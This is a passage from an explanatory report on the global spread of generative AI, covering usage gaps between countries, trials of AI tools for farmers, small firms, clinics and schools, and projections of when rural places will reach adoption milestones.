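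Much of the disagreement arises because a high correlation shows that countries with more suitable work use more AI, but not that use falls only as much as suitable work does. The three shares of suitable work above, 22.5, 31.0 and 48.7 percent, have a correlation of 0.99 with the corresponding rates of ChatGPT use, 0.7, roughly 5 and 25 percent. Yet the highest share of suitable work is about twice the lowest, while the highest rate of use is 36 times the lowest. The 101-country study standardised its figures to compare the two, which removes the difference in scale that the World Bank is pointing to.

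The study also compared middle-income countries with rich ones, whereas the World Bank found the widest gap in low-income countries. Its usage data come only from Claude, so they are biased towards programmers. The task descriptions come from American jobs and cover little of a smallholder's work. Because the American database has few farm tasks, the study used a European skills database as a check.

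The World Bank's comparison also has weaknesses. It counts visits to one chatbot's website, and its exposure measure covers only paid work, while people in poor countries use chatbots mainly for other things. Relative gaps between countries are much larger in the first years of a technology's spread than later, so the 36-fold difference in 2025 may be partly temporary. Still, a twelvefold shortfall is too big for these problems to explain fully. In low-income countries, a lack of phones, electricity, skills and support for local languages probably limits AI use more than the kinds of jobs people do. In middle-income countries, the effects of the two are harder to separate.

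### What people ask for

Daepp and Slaughter studied conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each country, leaving out anyone with fewer than five conversations, which gave them 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations. An AI model sorted each conversation into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. Its labels agreed with human reviewers' labels about as well as the reviewers' labels agreed with each other.

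In two-thirds of countries, most users used AI mainly for schooling. Schooling was more common in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income), as was paid work, to a lesser extent, while leisure was more common in richer ones (+0.69). On the early internet, by contrast, less educated users spent more of their time on entertainment.

The mix of questions people in low-income countries asked chatbots in 2024 may reflect who could use one. If hardly anyone is online, those who are will include many students, often in cities. Sampling 250 users from each country therefore compares rare early adopters in Chad with fairly ordinary users in Canada. The mix of questions in poor countries could change a great deal as AI spreads to people outside schools.

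Language further limited who used AI. English was heavily overrepresented among users in Asia and Africa, and languages that models handled badly were especially rare. Some users were probably bilingual and switched to English because it worked better. Many people who spoke only a local language presumably never started using AI, and conversation records can't show how many. Models have improved since 2024, so the pattern may now be weaker for widely spoken languages such as Swahili.

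Appel and colleagues found that more than half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, and that use was more varied in countries where people used Claude more. Even for similar kinds of tasks, people in low-use countries were more likely to hand Claude a complete task, while those in high-use countries more often learned from it or worked through a problem with it. One possible explanation is that some users in low-use countries, such as programmers at outsourcing firms in Bengaluru, have well-defined jobs to finish.

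The two studies seem to differ on whether people in poorer countries use AI mainly for homework or for code, probably because they looked at different products. Bing Copilot was a free general chatbot built into a search engine, and Claude is popular with software developers. Neither study describes farmers or traders. It would even be hard to fit a question about armyworm from a woman who grows maize to feed her family into Daepp and Slaughter's categories, because her farming is neither paid work nor a household chore in the usual sense.

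### What the counts miss

All of these measures count people who open a chatbot on their own device, but people in poor places often get AI in other ways.

Many people in poorer countries use Chinese models, such as those from DeepSeek, which offers a free chatbot and lets anyone download its models. Microsoft found that DeepSeek was most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and that its use was growing fast across Africa, helped by promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei. Counts of ChatGPT or Claude users leave these people out. Microsoft's estimates should include them, which may be another reason its figures for the Global South are higher.

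A farmer who asks an AI service a question over WhatsApp never visits a chatbot's website. Even if the service runs on Claude, her question won't appear in the country figures of Anthropic's index, because these cover only conversations on Claude's own website and app, and developers' services connect to the model by a different route. Calls to voice services from basic phones are even harder to track.

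Shared phones make several users look like one. If three neighbours ask about crops on the same phone, traffic data will probably show one visitor. Advice also travels by word of mouth. A farm adviser who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot and then speaks to 20 farmers counts as one user in usage data, though 21 people may have benefited.

These omissions make AI use in poor countries look lower than it is, but they would have to be very large to close the gap. Differences in jobs could explain all of the 36-fold gap in ChatGPT use only if uncounted users in low-income countries outnumbered counted ones by about eleven to one, even assuming rich countries had no uncounted users. That could be true of a district where one adviser has the only smartphone, but the poorest countries don't have enough advisers and shared phones for it to be true nationwide. Even Kenya, which is richer than any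 of them, has only one adviser for every 5,000 farmers.

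## Does AI pay for farmers, clinics and small firms?

Technologies tend to spread faster where they earn their users more money. The classic evidence comes from hybrid corn, which American seed companies began selling on a large scale in the early 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to its spread in each state and in smaller districts, estimating a starting date, speed and ceiling for each. The curves matched the data closely, with an R² of 0.98 or more (1 is a perfect fit), according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*. Griliches found that use climbed faster and levelled off higher where farmers could gain more by switching to hybrid seed. Some areas started late because seed companies had to breed hybrids suited to each region and went last to regions where they expected to earn little.

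Logistic curves fit most technologies that succeed, so the close fit does not prove that profit drove adoption. Griliches later said he was "not entirely happy" with a formula in which use grows simply because time passes. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) used later data and better techniques to reassess how well profit could explain the difference between states.

The gains from AI advice are harder to see than those from hybrid corn, which an Iowa farmer could judge by looking at a neighbour's field from the road. The best evidence therefore comes from randomised trials, in which researchers give a tool to some people at random and compare them with the rest.

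### Monsoon forecasts in Telangana

In the southern Indian state of Telangana, about 80 percent of the year's rain falls between June and September, and a late monsoon usually means a worse harvest. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, tested whether farmers benefit from knowing in advance when the rains will start. They offered a forecast to farmers in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon to farmers in another 50, and compared both groups with 100 villages that got neither.

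The forecast came from a statistical model that identifies tipping points in climate data, although the World Bank describes it as AI. The trial is still relevant because newer AI systems produce the same kind of forecast. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, the model predicts the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead, and tests on past data suggest it is right in about 73 percent of years.

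Before sharing the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to place ten beans on a calendar to show when the rains were likely to come. The forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon. This was bad news for the third of farmers who had expected the earliest rains, and they planted 22 percent less land than similar farmers without a forecast. It was good news for the third who had expected the latest rains. They planted 21 percent more land, spent 31 percent more on their farms and were 33 percent more likely to grow cash crops such as cotton.

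Profits did not clearly rise in either group. They fell by about $400 among farmers who cut back, though that could be chance (p = 0.089), and hardly changed among those who expanded. July floods, which the forecast did not cover, destroyed more of the expanding farmers' crops, probably because those farmers had planted more valuable crops. But across all the forecast villages, households consumed 7 percent more food per person. Burlig and colleagues estimate that overall welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, about half the gain another study found from irrigation. The World Bank also reports net savings of up to $560 for some farmers, but the trial's estimates for savings are imprecise.

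Farmers in the forecast villages had help beyond the forecast itself. Surveyors visited them at home on behalf of ICRISAT, a crop research institute with 50 years of work in the state, and showed them the forecast's track record. Telangana's government also paid farmers 5,000 rupees (about $61) per acre planted each season and offered them credit for seed and fertiliser. Many of those who wanted to expand could therefore afford to, whereas the Kenyan farmer who couldn't buy armyworm spray had no such help.

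Farmers were willing to pay very little for the forecast. Burlig and colleagues caution that this may understate its value, because villagers can get the forecast free from a neighbour who bought it. This sharing also makes the forecast a poor product for a private company to sell.

India's government has since paid to spread forecasts more widely. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* describes a programme that texted AI forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts arrived two to four weeks before the monsoon, giving farmers less time to change plans than those in the trial had. The organisers randomised the roll-out in Odisha, so researchers will be able to measure the effect of forecasts sent without a home visit.

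### Farm advice by phone

Most AI services for farmers give advice on crops rather than weather, and the evidence for them is weaker. Virtual Agronomist, a chatbot in seven African countries, covered 200,000 plots in its first year. The World Bank reports that its users' yields were 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it, and their profits 2.7 to 4.7 times what they had been before. But farmers weren't assigned to the service at random, so users may have been better managers or had more money for fertiliser. Prices or weather may also have improved between the two seasons. The Telangana trial, which made a fair comparison, found much smaller effects.

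In Ethiopia, an advisory programme replaced standard fertiliser recommendations with advice for each plot. Wheat yields rose by 38 percent, according to the World Bank. Better advice may well have caused much of the increase, but farmers still had to be able to buy the fertiliser.

The evidence is stronger for Ama Krushi, a phone service for farmers in Odisha. In a randomised evaluation, it improved farming practices, raised harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost at scale. But the service began in 2018 and added AI later, so the result is probably better evidence for cheap, well-timed phone advice than for generative AI.

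The World Bank compares what different kinds of advice cost:

| Type of advice | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Visits from a human adviser | $30–35 per farmer per year |
| Videos shown to groups of farmers | $3.50 per farmer |
| Automated phone services | As little as $0.15 per farmer per year |
| Conversations with generative AI | Less than $1 per conversation |

Generative AI is clearly cheaper than a human adviser, but it may not be cheaper than a recorded call. If a conversation cost 20 cents, serving a farmer who had ten a year would cost $2, or 13 times as much as the cheapest phone service. Early estimates suggest that its cost could fall to a tenth of that of earlier digital services. Until then, the case for generative AI depends on whether answers to a farmer's own questions are worth more than general advice, which trials of older services can't show.

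AI mistakes harm farmers more than most chatbot users. A farmer who follows wrong advice on pesticide doses could lose a crop. Advice that is sound in Kenya's Rift Valley can be harmful in the plains of Bihar.

Farmers use chatbots when they have a clear reason to. Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot that works in 11 Indian languages, handled about 2.7 million questions in the 186 days after it gained more advanced AI. Those questions were about a government income payment rather than crops, so they don't show whether the chatbot makes farms more profitable.

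### A business mentor in Kenya

The best-known trial with small firms produced no average gain. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements. Half got free use of an AI business mentor on WhatsApp, which ran on GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five pieces of practical advice. The other half got a standard business guide, so that both groups had something to make them think about their businesses. Researchers sent both groups regular reminders and surveyed them four times over the next two months.

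On average, the AI mentor had almost no effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been above the median gained about 15 percent, though the evidence for that gain is weak (p = 0.07). Those below the median did nearly 10 percent worse than similar owners without the mentor. The difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two groups used the mentor about equally. Among owners who asked it anything, a typical one sent about one business question a week, and roughly 15 percent never asked any.

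In 2024 the researchers thought the difference arose because struggling owners asked harder questions, such as how to save a failing shop, while successful ones asked how to expand. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they conclude that the difference came from which pieces of advice owners acted on, not from their questions or the AI's advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, argue that weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they couldn't tell it from good advice.

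That explanation fits the design, since an owner who gets five suggestions at a time has to choose among them. But the researchers reached this interpretation after seeing the results. Successful owners may also have had more money to carry out good suggestions, which would produce the same pattern.

The mentor cost a few dollars per person, so a 15 percent gain would cover its cost almost at once. Most business training costs hundreds of dollars per person, and an earlier review found that training raises profits by about 10 percent on average. Small firms' takings vary so much from month to month that even owners who gained might not notice. The owners whose businesses suffered might not have noticed either, and some kept using the mentor.

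These owners were also unlike most self-employed people in poor countries. The median owner was 26 and had a college degree, and a third of the sample already used ChatGPT every week. Market traders with little schooling may find it even harder to judge the advice.

Firms expect much more from AI than the trial's average result. In the World Bank's 2026 survey, firms in developing countries thought AI would most likely raise their output by 11 percent within three years, compared with 7 percent for American firms.

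### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who train for three years, provide much of Kenya's primary care. In 2025, researchers tested a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. As an officer types notes into a patient's electronic record, the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check them and warn of possible mistakes. The officer can ignore the warnings.

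Njeri, one such officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart problem. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave an AI decision support tool to 52 officers and compared them with 51 who worked without it. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for this, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. But the plausible range runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the tool may have made no difference.

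AI did improve the officers' written work. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis, treatment plan or notes as good were about 1.7 times as high with AI.

An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had more encouraging results. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Both results can be right because most primary care patients get better even if their officer makes a mistake, so fewer errors lead to only slightly fewer failures. Agweyu's team estimates that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A tool could therefore save a few children like Njeri's patient without a smaller trial detecting it.

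Officers often ignored good advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and rated about 92 percent of them safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 19.5 percent, and the panel found that 71.6 percent of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. The weaker Kenyan business owners, by contrast, seem to have acted on too much bad advice. In both trials, part of the benefit depended on people's ability to judge the AI's advice.

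The trial isolates the AI's effect unusually well because both groups of officers worked in the same clinics with the same electronic records. The model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But the saving may go to whoever pays for the drugs, such as the patient or an insurer, while the clinic pays for the AI. The 4 cents also excludes the computers, records system and maintenance staff that Penda already had.

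A rural public clinic that keeps notes on paper would have to buy all of these first. It might then gain more than Penda did, since Penda's regular audits and feedback left less room for improvement. AI tools also need to be adjusted to local conditions. In Nigeria, one AI system recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned medical norms from rich countries.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial and the global health organisation PATH sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Some of the researchers work for PATH or Penda and had reasons to hope for a better result, which makes their null finding more credible.

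### Tutoring in Nigerian schools

In a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria's Edo State, secondary students practised English with Microsoft's AI chatbot, Copilot, in after-school sessions for six weeks, with teachers in the room to guide them. The sessions raised their English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 59 percent of the comparison group. Girls and students with better grades gained the most.

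The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the gain combines the effect of the chatbot with the effects of the teachers, the computers and several more hours of English. The Kenyan mentor trial dealt with a similar problem by giving a guide to the participants who didn't get the mentor. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to give a second group of students the same sessions and computers without AI.

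Those complements are scarce in the countryside. The World Bank reports that in sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Nearly nine in ten of the region's 10-year-olds can't read a simple text, so a chatbot that teaches through written English would be of little use to them without a teacher's help.

### After the pilot

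None of these trials followed people long enough to find out whether they kept using the tools. The tutoring lasted six weeks, the researchers followed the business owners for two months, and the clinic trial ran for about 12 weeks. The Telangana results cover a single growing season. By contrast, Griliches could trace hybrid corn for more than 20 years, during which farmers had to buy new seed every spring with their own money.

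Use during a pilot is a poor guide to use afterwards, because pilots add support that usually ends with the funding. The Kenyan business owners got free access and regular reminders. The researchers in the earlier clinic study say their results required "active deployment" to get officers to use the tool. When a grant ends, someone still has to pay for the computing, the messages and the staff who answer complaints. The World Bank counts thousands of AI pilots in developing countries and says the harder task is to work out which are effective, which is partly a job for governments.

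Ama Krushi is the clearest case of an advisory service that continued after its pilot. Its founders planned from the start to hand it over, and the government of Odisha took full ownership in 2022, when it served about 3 million farmers. It now reaches more than 7 million. The service costs about 15 cents per farmer, or $1 million a year in total, while human advisers for the same number of farmers would cost more than $200 million.

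Some services also need people to introduce them to users. Rwanda's government found that a lack of trust and literacy, rather than access, was holding back its online services. Its Digital Ambassadors programme trained almost 42,000 people in 12 districts. This kind of support costs far more per person than a chatbot, and few pilots include it in their estimates.

The pilots may also understate what AI could do now. The Kenyan mentor ran on a model from 2023, and the clinics used one from May 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they would probably mislead weaker business owners less often. But better models won't do much for clinicians who ignore good warnings or farmers who can't afford fertiliser.

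### Who would pay?

General chatbots are the AI tools most likely to spread among small firms without a subsidy. An owner who already has a smartphone and some business skill can try one in a minute, and a gain of even a few percent would cover the cost. Weaker firms may get bad results at first, and their owners may warn neighbours against using chatbots. Use would then spread quickly among educated people and slowly among everyone else, as mobile phones in Kerala spread among fishermen long before they reached the rest of the population.

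Clinics with electronic records could also adopt AI without much help. Its cost of four cents a visit is small next to the other costs, and a private network may pay that for better records alone. In clinics without computers, a government or a donor would have to buy them first, and the evidence so far doesn't show that AI would benefit patients enough to justify the purchase.

Forecasts and basic farm advice will probably reach villages only if governments pay for them. They seem to be worth much more than the little they cost, but farmers won't pay much for information they can get from a neighbour. Farmers also find it hard to judge a forecast that is wrong about one year in four after only a season or two. A state that pays can reach tens of millions of people in a single season, as India did, because a text message needs no new phone, and that is much faster than hybrid corn spread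 through the United States.

Farming advice for a particular plot, in a language with few speakers, will probably need a subsidy because its market is small, as it was for seed companies in regions that grew little corn. But subsidizing the chatbot may achieve little unless farmers also get credit or cheaper inputs.

AI tutoring depends on subsidy more than the other uses do. Its benefits come years later, mostly to children whose parents can't pay for computers, and the successful trial needed teachers as well as software. How fast it spreads in rural schools will probably depend on how quickly governments can provide electricity, devices and trained staff.

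## How far behind will rural and poorly connected places be?

A date for AI's arrival means little unless it is tied to a stage. For rural places, three stages matter most:

- One adult in ten uses AI. By then, most villagers probably know somebody who does.
- Half of adults use it.
- Half of producers, from farms and market stalls to factories, use it as a routine part of their work.

Usage data support a rough projection of how many adults will use AI. The data on production come mainly from one survey of formal firms, so dates for that stage are closer to guesses.

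### A projection from current use

The share of working-age people in the Global South who used generative AI rose from 13.1 percent in the first half of 2025 to 16.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft figures that 凤凰网 reported.

To project these figures forward, take the share of people who use AI, s, and divide it by the share who will eventually join them, K − s, where K is the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of this ratio (the log-odds) rises by the same amount every year. That amount is the curve's speed, r. The time it takes to get from share s1 to share s2 is therefore:

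years = [ln(s2 / (K − s2)) − ln(s1 / (K − s1))] / r

With a ceiling of 75 percent, the South's log-odds were ln(13.1/61.9) = −1.55 in early 2025 and ln(16.2/58.8) = −1.29 in mid-2026. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.1 years apart, so the log-odds rose by about 0.23 a year. Half of adults corresponds to log-odds of ln(50/25) = 0.69. At that rate, the South would reach half of adults in (0.69 + 1.29) / 0.23, or about eight and a half years, in late 2034.

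Nobody can estimate the ceiling on AI use from such early data, so it is better to try several. A ceiling of 50 percent is close to the share of people in the South who have basic digital skills today. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI. A ceiling of 75 percent allows for internet access to keep growing from today's 65.7 percent. A ceiling of 90 percent would let AI use in the South eventually match the North's current level of internet use. RYT9 reports that AI use has already passed 70 percent in the United Arab Emirates, so high ceilings are possible where people have the basics.

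| Ceiling | Speed that fits the data | 30% of adults | Half of adults | Half of adults, if the speed is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 2030 | Never | Never |
| 75% | 0.23 | 2030 | 2034 | 2030 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 2030 | 2034 | 2029 |

All three curves reach 30 percent in 2030, so the choice of ceiling hardly matters until then. After that, the curve with the low ceiling follows a very different path from the other two.

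The same arithmetic for the Global North, with a ceiling of 95 percent and a speed of 0.28, gives late 2029 as the date it reaches half of adults. The South would reach that point five years later. Today the South is only about two years behind, since the North probably passed 16 percent, the South's current level, between late 2023 and mid-2024.

These dates may be too early. Extended back to November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the 75 percent curve implies that 8 percent of working-age people in the South were already using generative AI, but hardly anyone was. Use must have grown much faster in 2023 and 2024 than it does now. Many of the first users were probably students and office workers who were already online, and the people who haven't joined yet may be harder to reach. But the slowdown doesn't seem to have continued, since the speed rose from about 0.18 a year during 2025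 to between 0.25 and 0.3 in early 2026.

### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

AI has spread faster than the personal computer, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Dataconomy, describing Anthropic's 2025 study by Appel and colleagues, reports that personal computers in the United States took 20 years from their mass-market launch in 1981 to reach most homes. It also reports that the internet there took about five years to reach the level of use that generative AI reached in two.

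Counting from launch makes AI look faster than it would in a place that starts with nothing. Early internet users had to buy a computer and wait for a connection, while most chatbot users already had both. Log-odds allow a fairer comparison, because they measure how fast a technology spreads once some people have it:

| What spread | Period | Share | Ceiling assumed | Speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
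| Electricity in American non-farm homes | 1900–1930 | 5% to 85% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Mobile internet on one's own device, Africa | 2015–2024 | about 15% to 27% | 90% | 0.09 |
| AI, Global South | early 2025 to mid-2026 | 13.1% to 16.2% | 75% | 0.23 |
| AI, Global North | early 2025 to mid-2026 | 22.9% to 28.8% | 95% | 0.28 |
| AI, Thailand | early to mid-2026 | 12.4% to 13.4% | 75% | 0.37 |
| AI, South Korea | late 2025 to mid-2026 | 30.7% to 40.6% | 95% | 0.71 |

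The Thai figure covers a single quarter, and South Korea is a rich country where nearly everyone is online. But the two cases suggest that a speed of 0.5 is possible for a few years where people have phones and the models suddenly improve in their language. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* attributes the recent acceleration in Asia partly to models getting better at Asian languages.

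Mobile internet has spread across Africa at well under half the speed of AI in the South as a whole. Where few people are online, AI use can't keep growing faster than internet access for long.

### Villages where the connection is still spreading

A projection for such a village needs two parts, the share of adults who are online and the share of online adults who use AI. Rural Nigeria is a useful example because GSMA has measured internet use there, at 28 percent of adults in 2024. Suppose that share rises by two percentage points a year. Across Africa, the share of people online with their own device rose by about 1.4 points a year between 2015 and 2024, but that figure includes children, so the rise among adults was probably faster.

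Nobody has measured how many rural Nigerians who are online use AI. Microsoft's figures imply that about a quarter of internet users in the Global South do, but only 4.7 percent of internet users in lower-middle-income countries visited ChatGPT in April 2025. The table therefore uses two starting values for 2026, 5 percent and 20 percent. In both cases, AI use among people online grows towards a ceiling of 90 percent at a speed of 0.25.

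| Year | Adults online | Adults using AI, low start | Adults using AI, high start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32% | 2% | 6% |
| 2030 | 40% | 5% | 16% |
| 2035 | 50% | 16% | 33% |
| 2040 | 60% | 36% | 49% |
| 2045 | 70% | 55% | 61% |

One adult in ten uses AI by 2028 with the high start and by 2033 with the low one. Half of adults use it by 2041 with the high start and by 2044 with the low one, so a fourfold difference in AI use today changes that date by only three years. If the share of adults online grew by 1.4 points a year instead of two, AI use would reach half of adults between 2045 and 2048. If it grew by three points a year, AI use would reach half of adults in 2038 with the high start. For the first few years, the spread of AI depends mostly on whether people who are already online find it useful, but in the long run it depends more on how soon everyone else gets a phone that can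 connect.

The calculation leaves out voice services and shared phones, which could let people use AI without being online themselves. It also leaves out the possibility that AI gives people a new reason to buy a smartphone. Both would make the dates earlier.

### The World Bank's scenarios

In the World Bank's 2026 report on AI and development, economists project AI use to 2055. In their baseline, which they consider most likely, AI use follows an S-curve like the internet's. By 2055, it reaches 95 percent of people in rich countries and 75 percent in all other countries, taken as one group. Use in this poorer group grows more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap between the groups still widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. In their gap-closing scenario, use rises in a straight line to 95 percent in both groups by 2055, and the poorer group reaches nearly 20 times today's level by 2035.

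For the result to be nearly 20 times the starting share, poorer countries must have started at about 1.8 percent of their population, because a straight line to 95 percent over thirty years covers a third of the distance in the first ten. The same calculation gives a starting share of about 26 percent for rich countries. From 1.8 percent, the baseline implies a little over 18 percent for poorer countries in 2035.

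The 1.8 percent is almost certainly too low. The economists estimated it from mobile visits to ChatGPT, which miss nearly all use in China and all use of other chatbots. If about 1.4 billion people live in rich countries and 6.7 billion in the rest, the starting shares imply roughly 480 million users, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

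Microsoft's figure for the South is 16.2 percent of people aged 15 to 64, which is at least a tenth of the whole population. On the 75 percent curve above, the South would pass the baseline's 2035 level around 2030.

The low starting figure for AI use also affects one of the Bank's main conclusions, that the pace of adoption matters more for AI's effects than technical progress does. The economists argue that fast adoption could raise use 20-fold, while fast technical progress would raise the share of jobs exposed to AI only fourfold. Much of that difference comes from the low starting figure. If use started at Microsoft's figure, it would reach everyone before it had grown tenfold.

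The baseline's endpoints are assumptions too. Nobody estimated the 75 percent from data on AI, and because the curve has to pass through that figure in 2055, it can't show whether use will level off at 50 or 90 percent.

The gap-closing scenario assumes much slower growth in rich countries than Microsoft has recently measured. It requires them to add only 2.3 points a year, but the North has been adding more than five. Poorer countries would need to add about 3.1 points a year, and the South has been adding 2.8. On the logistic curves above, the gap between North and South grows from 12.6 points today to about 28 in 2035 and then starts to narrow. This supports the Bank's forecast that the gap will widen over the next decade, although its levels for poorer countries look too low.

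Neither scenario gives much information about the poorest places, because the economists put China, Brazil and Chad in the same group. Even if use levels off at 30 percent in places with a tenth of the group's people, the group will average 75 percent as long as use reaches 80 percent among the rest.

### Do gaps between places close?

The most optimistic evidence on how quickly AI use evens out comes from the United States. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) estimated that use of its chatbot Claude per person would be about equal across American states in two to five years. Its economists scored each state on the index that Anthropic had already used for countries, where average use scores 1. They then assumed that each state's distance from 1, on a logarithmic scale, shrinks by the same factor, β, every three months:

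ln(index now) = β × ln(index three months ago)

If β is 1, the gaps never close. If β is 0.89, a state that starts with an index of 0.5 reaches about 0.65 after a year and 0.94 after five years. Half of the gap closes in ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters.

The simplest estimate, based on changes between August and November 2025, was a β of about 0.77, which would close 90 percent of the gap in just over two years. But small samples make convergence look faster than it is. A state that scored low in August by chance will usually score closer to average in November, even if nothing has changed. To correct for this, the economists predicted each state's August score from its mix of jobs, which isn't affected by that chance variation. The corrected β was 0.86 to 0.89, which would close 90 percent of the gap in four to five years. Both estimates were imprecise, and one was consistent with no convergence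 at all.

In March, Anthropic (2026) found that the gaps between states were still closing, but more slowly. It estimated that they would take five to nine years to close, longer than it had estimated before. The five states that used Claude most had 24 percent of per-person use in February, down from 30 percent the previous August. The main text of the June edition, Anthropic (2026), has no newer estimate.

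Even five to nine years would be fast. Anthropic's economists compare it with the roughly 50 years that important twentieth-century technologies took to spread across the United States. The comparison is loose because the 50-year figure comes from a study of how hiring for technology-related jobs spread between regions, which takes far longer than trying a chatbot.

The gaps in Claude use between countries did not close. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 45 percent of population-adjusted use in one edition and 48 percent in the next. American states share a language, a currency and near-universal electricity, which probably explains part of why use converged between states but not between countries. Convergence between states also doesn't mean that villages are catching up, because a state's average can rise through its cities alone. Five to nine years is probably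 close to the fastest time in which a gap between well-connected places can close.

### What could speed AI up or slow it down

People with little schooling may take to AI more easily than they took to the internet. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) compares AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in the year when about as many people in the same country were online. In Spain, for example, 38 percent of people used generative AI in 2025, and 37 percent used the internet in 2003. The gap there between people with high and low education was 30 points for AI (51 against 20 percent) and 56 points for the internet (71 against 15 percent). Across the 16 countries, the median gap was 29 points for AI and 56 for the internet, and 15 countries had a smaller gap for AI.

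The result is weaker when the gap is measured as a ratio instead of a difference in points. Highly educated people were about 2.8 times as likely as the least educated to use AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet. But that improvement was no longer statistically clear after Watanabe removed the five countries whose comparison year was the first in their internet data. Many more Europeans have degrees now than in the early 2000s, which also affects the comparison. In checks that accounted for education levels, which covered only seven or eight countries, the gap shrank by only 10 or 11 points.

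The study also had to leave out most countries where the internet spread early, because internet use there was already too high when the surveys began. In several countries, the low-education group includes many teenagers who are still at school and use AI heavily. Bick, Blandin and Deming, whom Watanabe cites, found that AI use in the United States differed by education much as personal computer use once did, but they addressed a different question by comparing the two technologies by years since launch.

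None of these studies covers a place where many adults can't read or don't have a phone. But they suggest that asking a question in ordinary language is easier than learning to use a computer, and speaking the question should be easier still.

Data on firms give some support for expecting a fast start. In the World Bank's survey of six developing countries, more than seven in ten small firms already used messaging apps, had a website or social media page, and used standard office software. In Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that still keep mainly handwritten records were using AI in some form, mostly chatbots on phones. Formal firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported about as much AI use as American ones, so the lower average for the six countries comes from India, Jordan, Mexico and Thailand. Leading models have also become considerably cheaper to use, and developers can download free models and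 adapt them to local languages.

The gap was wider for more advanced uses of technology. Among firms with at least 20 workers, American firms led those in the six countries by 6 points in using basic digital tools, 24 points in using any AI, and 48 points on an index of how advanced the use was, where large American firms score 100. Firms with better management were more likely to use AI at all, and management improves slowly.

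Practice may widen the gap further. Anthropic's March edition reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about four percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. These early users may have been more skilled to begin with. But if they improved through practice, people who start later will still be behind when they get access.

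Governments in the poorest countries have done the least to prepare. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

The factors that speed up AI's spread mostly help people who already have a phone, a signal and some schooling, so they bring forward the date when one adult in ten uses AI. Everyone else will start later because they lack other things they need to use AI, and these gaps delay routine use in production the most.

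### Estimated delays by kind of place

The table below gives this reference's own estimates. The estimate for cities in rich countries starts from American metropolitan counties, where 32.9 percent of people used AI in early 2026. At the North's speed, half would use it by late 2028. For the rural parts of rich countries and for middle-income countries, the dates when half of adults would use AI assume speeds between 0.2 and 0.4. The rural parts of rich countries start from 16 percent, the figure measured in rural American counties. Middle-income cities start from 20 percent and middle-income villages from 10 percent, both guesses based on the Southern average. The ranges for African villages come from the Nigerian calculation.

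Places without electricity or a phone signal have no AI adoption trend to project forward. The share of American farms with electricity took roughly 15 years to rise from a tenth to half, even with cheap federal loans. If power and phones spread through the remotest villages at that pace, starting around 2030, half of the adults there could be using AI in the late 2040s at the earliest.

The dates for production rest mostly on judgement. In the World Bank's survey, 24 percent of American firms and 10 percent of firms in the six developing countries used AI agents or automation in 2026. At a speed of 0.25, half of American firms would use them in about 2031, and half of firms in the six countries in about 2037. One-person businesses and farms would take longer. Farmers could also rely on AI in production through services like India's text-message monsoon forecasts before many of them use a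 chatbot.

| Kind of place | One adult in ten uses AI | Half of adults use AI | Years behind rich cities (half of adults) | Half of producers use it routinely | What would move the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in rich countries | By about 2023 | 2028–2030 | – | 2030–2036 | How quickly firms reorganise |
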